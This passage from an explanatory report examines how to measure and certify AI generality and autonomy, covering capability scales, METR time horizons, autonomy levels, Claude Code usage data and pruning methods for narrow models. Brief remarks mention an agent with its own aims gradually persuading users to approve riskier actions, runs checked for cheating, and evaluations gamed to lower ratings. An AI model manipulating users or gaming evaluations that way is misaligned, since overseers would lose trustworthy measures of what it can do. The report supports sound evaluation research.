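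Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale and had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. They then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success against the level of demand. From each curve they calculated an ability level, which does not depend on how other models did. Comparing a system's abilities with a task's demands predicts whether the system will succeed. For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Predictions based on demand levels were better than those of programs that used the questions' text, especially for new kinds of task.

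This is more useful to a certifier than a general score because it predicts and explains failure on untested tasks. It is still too coarse for some purposes. Five scales for all of human knowledge cannot distinguish a model that lacks knowledge of virology from one that has it, if their knowledge of biology is otherwise the same.

### One factor behind many scores

It would be easier to judge a system's ability in untested domains if its skills were correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for such a factor in language models and found one that accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Krakauer also cites an earlier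 study by Ilić and Gignac, which found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

The way companies develop models partly explains this pattern. Newer models are better at almost everything, different companies train on much of the same text, and developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is weak evidence at best.

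If the pattern holds, a developer who trains a language model in the usual way should not expect it to turn out narrow by accident, and a model that does well in the tested domains probably has some skill in untested ones. Anyone who claims that a language model is narrow therefore has the burden of proof. The pattern doesn't cast doubt on AlphaFold's narrowness, because Krakauer studied only language models. The factor describes how a group of models differ from one another, not how general any one model is, and adding or removing models can change it.

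### Why a low score does not show narrowness

A system may get a low generality score because it is narrow, but also because the tests missed what it can do. The ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so the drug-discovery software that generated thousands of potentially toxic molecules would probably score close to zero. That score would fairly reflect the software's breadth, but a system with a dozen specialised skills outside the ten domains would get the same score.

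Refusals also lower the score, because a model that refuses to answer a question gets the same mark as one that can't answer it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, is about measuring what systems tend to do as well as what they can do.

The most important explanation for certification is that a system may be weak today but quick to learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish "actual" generality, the breadth of existing skill, from "potential" generality, the capacity to acquire new skills across many domains. Their experiments measured only actual generality. GPT-5's zero for storing memories doesn't measure potential generality either. It concerns what the model retains by itself between sessions, and a developer could still teach the model a new subject by fine-tuning it.

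Every measure based on current scores would treat a chess program with hand-written rules and strategy the same as a learning system like MuZero that has so far trained only on chess. Both play only chess and score zero at Go. The learning system could learn Go from practice games, but engineers would have to rewrite the hand-written program. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as typically needing some human reprogramming or reconfiguration when its context changes even a little. By that standard, only the hand-written program is clearly narrow.

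### What a narrowness measure would need

A measure of narrowness would have to start from a declared scope that is precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a given task falls inside it. For example, the scope could be "classifying chest X-rays into ten named conditions", but "medical imaging" would be too vague.

It would then need scores on tasks outside that scope, both close to it and far from it. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that a test of broad ability should use tasks that are new to whoever is taking it, since practice can produce skill at one task without any wider ability. The outside tasks should likewise be kept from developers, who could otherwise train the system to fail them. The certifier should report the highest outside score as well as the average, because the average can hide a second area of competence. A system that scores 0 in 99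 outside domains and 0.9 in one has an average of only 0.009.

The other requirement is to measure the resources needed to extend the system to a new domain. For each outside domain *d*, let *c*(*d*) be the smallest amount of data, computing power or expert time that anyone has needed to bring the system up to a set standard. Let *c*₀(*d*) be the amount needed to train a system of the same design to that standard from scratch. The ratio *c*(*d*)/*c*₀(*d*) roughly indicates how much of a head start the existing system provides. Suppose training from scratch takes 1,000 hours on a particular chip. If one "narrow" system needs 900 hours and another needs 5, their ratios are 0.9 and 0.005, even though both may score zero in that domain today.

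The ratio could mislead if it is reported without the absolute cost. For example, a system could have a ratio near 1 for noughts and crosses and still learn the game in minutes, because the game is so easy. The certifier should also compare the cost with that of other routes to the same ability. If a suitable general model is available to download, few people will bother to convert an X-ray classifier, whatever its ratio. The value of *c*(*d*) reflects only the cheapest method found so far, so it can fall when somebody finds a cheaper one. It also differs from the computing power used in the original training, which some legal thresholds use as a stand-in for generality.

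A certifier would also have to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing it with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it, but they point out that a search tool turns a test of recall of historical facts into a test of searching. To assess narrowness, it would make sense to test both the complete system and the model inside it, which may be much broader.

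None of the measures above covers both a system's scores on tasks outside its declared scope and how quickly it learns such tasks. The closest to a measure of learning speed is "domain distance", from *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), which applies to systems that write small programs to do tasks such as searching the web or posting to Twitter. An evaluator takes the best program for a new task and compares it with the programs the system produced for its training tasks. The distance is the difference from the nearest match. It indicates how unfamiliar the task is, which would help evaluators choose tasks at different distances from the declared scope. But it doesn't measure how quickly the system would learn the task, and it relies on comparing explicit programs, which a neural network does not normally produce.

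Many parts of a better measure already exist. The demand scales could help an evaluator choose outside tasks, and fine-tuning experiments could estimate how much training a system would need to learn them, as researchers already do for knowledge removed from general models. The main obstacle is the number of experiments, because every outside domain needs its own training runs and nobody can list all the domains. A realistic certificate would therefore name the domains that matter most, such as hacking or virology for a system meant to read X-rays, and state how much training the system would need to learn each one.

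## Measuring autonomy

An agent's autonomy can mean what the model can complete alone, what its developers designed the system to do alone, or what its users let it do alone. Researchers have measured each of these separately, and the results can differ widely for the same agent. For example, a coding agent may be able to finish a day's work by itself, but the product built around it may stop for approval before every command, and a user who tires of clicking may switch the approvals off.

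When measuring autonomy, it is easy to mix up a system's design, the authority it has been given, and its ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 4 to help decide who should have access to a system. A system at level 0 only responds to direct prompts, which depends on its design. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority that somebody has to grant. At level 4 it can acquire resources or modify its own deployment, which depends at least partly on its ability. A powerful model in a plain chat window could be at level 0 by design and level 4 by ability.

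### What a model can complete alone

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of ability, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

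METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Nobody helps during a run. A program scores the result, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

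*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *p*(*t*) is the agent's predicted chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how much that chance falls each time the task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Suppose that a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The same curve gives these values:

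| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't limit this model to tasks under two hours. It would still finish about one in 14 tasks that take a person a full working week. It would also fail nearly a quarter of half-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only about 24 minutes.

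The percentages are averages over tasks that differ widely. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning an agent therefore helps with only some tasks.

The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in a small fraction of that time. A developer cannot reach a long horizon by stringing short tasks together. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide the problems among themselves. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex program in which each repair exposes a new fault.

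### Models outgrowing the tests

In early 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

When METR changed its task suite, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models were the same. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. On the new suite, the horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days instead of every 165, but the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about seven months.

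The scaffold also had some effect. METR had switched testing software at the same time, and when it ran five models on the old tasks in both set-ups, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. A time horizon therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold. Finding the most a model can do alone means looking for the scaffold that suits it best.

The largest problem was that few tasks remained that the best models couldn't do. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and the estimates of how long they take humans are often guesses. The choice of statistical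 method also matters more at these long horizons. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, which lowered some of them by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR could therefore tell that the strongest models of that time had long horizons, but it could not measure them reliably.

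Its next update came out in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

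The models did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for autonomy because an agent working alone for weeks would have to decide what was worth doing next, and a program cannot easily check whether that decision was right.

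### What the horizon leaves out

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Increasing a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

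The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can score them, and they require no knowledge of a company's history or of recent conversations with a client. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the whole piece of work was judged rather than only the part an automatic test could check.

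*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the METR figures from a general capability index. Poor results in office work are still only limited reassurance for someone who wants to cap a system's autonomy, because breaking into a computer network can be a well-defined task with a clear test of success, much more like METR's tasks than like managing a research project.

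The horizon also combines autonomy with capability. A robotic lawn mower that works unattended all summer would score zero on METR's suite because it cannot program. A model that fails a long task may lack the skill for one hard step or may lose track of the plan, and the horizon is the same either way. In the first case, a person can supply the answer to that step, and the agent may need no help after that.

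### What developers design a system to do alone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something developers choose. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguish it from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many powerful tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

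They divide autonomy into five levels according to the role left to the user. To show that the level need not depend on ability, they give the same agent the same request each time, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on request | The plan and all important decisions |
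| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the work | The plan, the division of labour and the right to take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the whole job, but asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests for changes and pauses |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | Approvals, refusals and passwords |
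| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision and delivers a finished report | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

The roles describe real differences in how much a person can change the outcome, but the gaps between neighbouring levels vary in size. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent might fail a test of whether it can earn money alone, while an L5 agent passes. If the L4 agent needed only one click of approval, the two are about equally risky. They also worry that bored users will approve everything, and that an agent with its own aims could exploit this by gradually persuading users to accept riskier actions.

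### Assisted evaluation

An ordinary benchmark cannot reveal which level an agent is at, because it records only whether the agent succeeded. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a helper stands by while the agent works. The helper can be a person or another AI system. The evaluator first sets a threshold *T*, the success rate that the agent has to reach, and then proceeds as follows:

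1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at L5.
2. If it falls short, the helper takes part in the way an L4 user would, by approving and rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the helper gives the kind of advice that an L3 user would, and so on down the levels. The helper keeps a log of every kind of involvement.
3. When the agent reaches *T*, the evaluator uses the log to decide which level the involvement best fits.

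Reaching L1 this way takes five rounds. To save money, an evaluator can start at the level they expect of the agent and then try a round with more or less help.

This procedure fits the definition poorly. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design choice that can be independent of capability, but their test finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on capability. Suppose an agent scores 60% alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice. It is rated L5 if *T* is 50%, L4 if *T* is 70% and L3 if *T* is 85%, although its design is the same. Harder tasks would also lower its level, so a developer who wanted a low rating could ask for a demanding test.

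An agent can also fail the unassisted round because its software refuses to execute a command until somebody approves it, or because it is bad at the task. Both kinds of agent would be rated below L5, but the second could rise to L5 as soon as its developer installed a better model. Another agent might ask ten questions but carry on without help when nobody answers. Feng and colleagues use both "requested" and "needed" to describe the involvement that the evaluation should measure. This agent would get a low autonomy rating based on the involvement it requests and a high one based on the involvement it needs.

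A certifier could fix much of this by running the test twice. The first run, with all approval steps in place, would show whether they stop the agent when no user responds. The second would show how much the agent could do without them. If the agent did much more in the second run, that would mean the system's low autonomy depends on the approval software and not on the model's limits.

### Reading the code

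Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed a cheaper method, inspecting the code that runs an agent instead of running the agent. An inspector can see whether the program waits for a user to click before it sends an email, which tools it offers the model, and whether it stops after a fixed number of steps. This comes closer to measuring a design choice than assisted evaluation does, because the result doesn't depend on how difficult the tasks are. It is also safer, because the agent doesn't act.

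Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and the user interact. Much of that behaviour comes from the model's weights, and nobody can determine it by reading them. If the code lets the model decide when to ask for help, an inspector cannot tell whether it will ask at every step or never. An approval step in the code is better evidence, but an inspector still has to find out who can turn it off.

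### What users allow

Users can often turn it off, and the fullest evidence on how they use that option comes from one company, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the public interface through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the public interface it sees only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a piece of code or sending a message. It analysed a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

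Anthropic researchers measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the increase came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, when many new users were arriving.

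Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so seems less autonomous. Several agents working in parallel also shorten the turn. Approvals are more direct evidence. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

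Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step. That is plausible for software, where a user can run the program and see whether it works. This way of supervising is less reassuring when actions can't be undone, because a late interruption doesn't help. The two groups may also differ in more than experience, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

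The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Among the tool calls from other companies' software, the share with some form of human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

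A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes detected a human where there was none, so true human involvement is probably lower. The data can also understate involvement, because a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the most alarming actions, such as stealing passwords, were probably security tests. All the data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average Claude Code use at 20 hours a week, so many people will quickly become experienced users.

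Anthropic compares its 99.9th percentile turn length, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours. The company warns that the numbers are not directly comparable, since METR's is the time a human would need for the task and Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. It still concludes that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. If that is right, autonomy in use could rise quickly without any new model, just because users changed their habits or settings.

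Users may also grant more autonomy than they realise. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to give any instructions because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

### How strongly a system pursues a goal

None of these measures, including horizon and permissions, shows whether an agent gives up when it meets an obstacle or looks for a way round it. This difference matters a great deal for loss of control, so Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour and autonomy as separate dimensions.

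*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) defines goal-directedness as how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal, while allowing for mistakes, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For example, a heating controller might only be able to switch on or off. If it always makes the choice that brings the room closer to 20 degrees, an observer who knows this can predict every decision, and gains one bit of information per decision compared with tossing a coin. If it makes that choice 90% of the time, the gain is about 0.53 bits. If it switches at random, the gain is zero. As the controller shows, a system can be strongly goal-directed without being dangerous.

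For language models, it is hard to know which goals to test and what random behaviour would look like. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) use a more practical method that starts from a goal given to the model. They measure the model's skills on small subtasks, estimate how well it should do on the full task if it used those skills fully, and compare this estimate with its actual performance. They found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed, and that prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

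This method separates effort from ability, which the time horizon cannot do. If a model has all the skills for a long task but fails because it doesn't apply them, its short time horizon is a poor guide to what it could do after a little more training. Neither method establishes a limit on autonomy, though. A model may pursue the test's goals with little persistence and another goal with much more, and a fully goal-directed agent may still wait for permission at every step.

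### Setting an upper limit

Usage data can't certify that a system's autonomy stays below some level, because they record only what users allowed in the past. If a product has an automatic approval setting, the limit of its autonomy is whatever the agent can do with that setting on, even if only one user in five chooses it.

Certification is most secure when it rests on what the model is unable to do, but the 50% horizon is the wrong measure of that. For a dangerous task, someone may need only one success, so a certifier would want the task length at which success is very rare. On the curve with a slope of 0.6, the success rate falls to 1% at about 200 times the 50% horizon. A certifier could therefore claim that a model has less than a 1% chance of completing a task that takes a person a 40-hour week only if the model's 50% horizon were no more than about 12 minutes.

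GPT-4 met that condition, with a horizon of under four minutes on the revised suite, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 60 minutes, did not. Even the 12-minute figure is unreliable, because it lies in the range where Fithian found that human time is a very weak predictor of difficulty for AI, and because confirming a 1% success rate would require a very large number of long tasks. A better scaffold would also raise the horizon. The measure can therefore support an upper limit on what weak models can do, at least for the kinds of task in the suite. For the strongest models, it instead provides evidence of the minimum they can do.

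When a model is highly capable, the limit on autonomy has to come from the parts of the system's design that software outside the model enforces. For example, if a hosted agent cannot execute any command without separate approval, an inspector can find that limit in the code and test it by leaving approval requests unanswered. The limit applies only to the model's use within that system.

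## Training a narrow model, or cutting a general one down

The best AI systems for writing software can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. A developer who wants only the programming skill can train a new network on code alone, or start with a general model and try to remove everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both and found that some skills are very hard to learn without practice at simpler ones, and that skills in a trained network often share parts, which makes it hard to remove one and keep another.

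### Why practising only the hard skill can fail

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task in which a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and decides whether a subset of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. The string begins with control bits, which determine which of the remaining bits (the task bits) count towards the answer. The network has to learn this rule from examples.

Suppose there are three control bits, A, B and C, and nine task bits. A stands for task bits 1, 4 and 8, B for 2, 5 and 9, and C for 3, 6 and 7. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1, the answers are:

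| Control bits switched on | Values that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | Even |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | Odd |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | Even |
| A, B and C | All nine | Odd |

The last row is a composite skill. A network can count the 1s among all nine bits, or it can combine the three simpler answers. For example, if two of those answers are even and one is odd, the total is odd.

The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit stood for four task bits, so the composite skill depended on 16 of the 64. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple skills and the composite one, and 27 of them learned the composite skill within two billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, and none learned it within the same limit. Only a fifth of the mixed examples were composite, so more training on the composite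 skill can't explain the difference.

The explanation is that a network learns little from being nearly right. If it has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits, it still does no better than guessing, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the simple skills, it only needs to combine four answers.

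Michaud and colleagues think that the early layers of the network compute the simple answers and a later layer combines them. In support of this, only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite skill, compared with 27 of 40 with two hidden layers. Widening the single layer until the two designs had about the same number of weights didn't help. But even the networks with one hidden layer did better with mixed training than with composite examples alone, so combining answers from an earlier layer can't be the whole explanation.

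If real skills depend on one another this strongly, a developer may have to train a broad model to get one narrow skill. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong the effect is elsewhere. In most real tasks, a model can get partial results with only part of the skill. A translation program that has learned half the vocabulary gets some of the sentence right, and training can build on that.

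### How much general text a specialist needs

Language models show a milder version of the effect. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted a large collection of web text into 16 clusters and trained a specialist on each. At 1.3 billion weights, specialists trained only on their own cluster did much worse than a model trained on the whole collection. Specialists that first shared a general training phase of about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) roughly matched that model.

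A shortage of data may partly explain this. The 16 specialists shared one training budget, so at the smallest budget, 120 billion tokens, each specialist without a general phase was trained on only 7.5 billion. Much smaller models, which need less text, did better without a general phase. In a larger run that spent just under half its budget on general training, the specialists were on average 9.33% better than a fully general model on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That average covers five specialised collections, which included legal and scientific documents.

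For programming, general text seems to matter less than developers often suppose. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, compared three training mixes for a coding model:

| Code, text and maths (%) | Two coding scores | Two maths scores | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 49.8 and 40.3 | 10.3 and 23.8 | 42.8 |
| 85, 10, 5 | 43.3 and 36.2 | 26.1 and 52.5 | 56.8 |
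| 70, 20, 10 | 48.3 and 38.3 | 33.2 and 64.5 | 62.9 |

Hui and colleagues chose the last mix because it had the best overall average, and suggested that text and maths may help with code. Yet both coding scores were highest with code alone. The other material mainly improved mathematics and general knowledge, which a developer who wants a narrow model would rather leave out. Even the code-only model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on the general knowledge test. Hui and colleagues describe the series as continued training based on Qwen2.5, a family of general models, so some of that knowledge may have come from Qwen2.5. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a later coding model that uses a similar mix of 78% code, 12% text and 10% maths.

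In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) got a different result for code. They took small models that had begun training on web text and compared adding 20% code to the mix with switching entirely to code. After fine-tuning on Python, the mixed version of their 160-million-weight model had a loss (a measure of its errors) of 2.134, against 2.219 for the version that switched. But the versions also differed in timing, since the mixed one began to see code after 12.6 billion tokens and the other only after 83 billion. In a separate test, starting early with 80% code gave the best results, so the timing may matter more than the general text.

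DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also supports introducing specialist material early. The company mixed a small amount of it into general training from the beginning, then fine-tuned on the same material. On mathematical proofs, a model with one billion weights beat one with three billion that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. The same method closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes for written music, but only 23% for chemistry. The resulting models also kept more of their general knowledge than models specialised late, which benefits most customers but makes the method poorly suited to producing narrow models.

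### Pruning and distillation

The alternative is to start with a general model and cut parts out. To decide which parts, Michaud and colleagues give each neuron an ablation score:

*s* = | average loss with the neuron removed − average loss of the whole network |

Researchers score each neuron by how much removing it changes the loss, measured only on the task they want to keep. Greedy pruning then removes the lowest-scoring neurons first until the network is as small as required. Testing every neuron this way is slow in a large model, so researchers instead estimate the scores from the loss's gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Briefly training the pruned network on the same task repairs some of the damage.

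Pruning would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested how close networks come to this by training some on two separate families of parity skills, then trying to keep the composite skill from one family while removing the composite skill from the other. They pruned as much as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill. A little further training often recovered some of the unwanted skill, because many neurons contributed to both, though they don't give a rate. Results varied greatly across five network widths and five random starting points for each, and in some networks the unwanted skill did disappear, so a developer couldn't assume from one success that the same procedure would work on the next network.

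They had more success when they reorganised the network before pruning it. The group-lasso penalty adds a cost for every neuron that stays in use:

*R* = Σₙ √(Σᵢ *w*ₙᵢ²)

Here *w*ₙᵢ is the *i*th weight of neuron *n*. Training minimises the loss on the wanted task plus λ*R*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two weights of 1 add √2, or about 1.41, to *R* if they belong to the same neuron, but 2 if they belong to different neurons. The penalty therefore favours packing the wanted skill into few neurons and letting the weights of the others fall to zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune the parity network harder, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. Developers can also separate skills from the start. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a model that stores hazardous knowledge in parts its developers can later cut out.

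Distillation trains a new, smaller "student" model to reproduce the general model's outputs on the chosen task, leaving the general model unchanged. The student learns from the probabilities the general model assigns to every possible answer, which carry more information than the correct answer alone. If the task is reading handwritten digits, for example, the general model might give a badly written 8 a 90% probability of being an 8 and a 7% probability of being a 6, which also teaches the student that the two digits look alike.

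Michaud and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch on handwritten digits, with recognising even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised 98.7% of all digits. Each smaller network had to reach 97% on the even ones. Pruning needed less data to achieve this than the other two methods, and only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

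For language, they tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, into a specialist in predicting Python code. Pruning did a lot of damage, but further training on Python quickly repaired it. For a given model size and amount of training data, pruning and retraining worked much better than training a new model or distilling one from a larger Llama. The comparison leaves out the training of the original general model, so it applies only if somebody has already built one.

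After enough further training, models with random parts removed did about as well as models with the lowest-scoring parts removed. In one case, their losses were about 1.300 and 1.301. The scoring method, at least, did not find a separate set of "Python neurons" to keep.

They also did not test whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities. The pruned digit network may still have recognised odd digits, and the pruned Llama may still have answered some questions about Roman history correctly. These experiments support using pruning to make a small specialist, but only the parity task provides evidence that pruning can make a narrow one.

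### Where narrow training works

Several of the most successful AI systems did not need broad training. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures, and later versions of AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against themselves. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI system that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time. According to ECMWF, the system beats the best physics-based models on many measures by up to 20%, although its grid is coarser (31 km instead of 9 km) and forecasters still need the physics-based system for fine detail. Such models learn by stepping from one recorded state of the atmosphere to the next (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*), which requires no text.

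In all these domains, the input and output have a fixed form, measurements or the rules of a game provide a clear score, and data is plentiful or can be generated. The simpler skills are also part of the domain. A Go program that plays itself plays weak opponents before strong ones, so it gets something like the mixed training in the parity experiment while learning only Go. A programming assistant has no such boundary, because its next user may want software for tax returns or tracking birds, and will describe it in ordinary language.

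Michaud and colleagues gave self-driving cars as another example, since such systems don't need to train on a broad body of text. That has become less true. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with one part trained using Gemini, Google's general model, to draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, this part can prompt the car to turn round even though the lane beside it is clear. Waymo also distils large driving models into smaller ones that fit in the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so a specialised system still handles immediate reactions. General knowledge seems to help most with rare events, which a narrow dataset is least likely to include.

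### Small specialists in language

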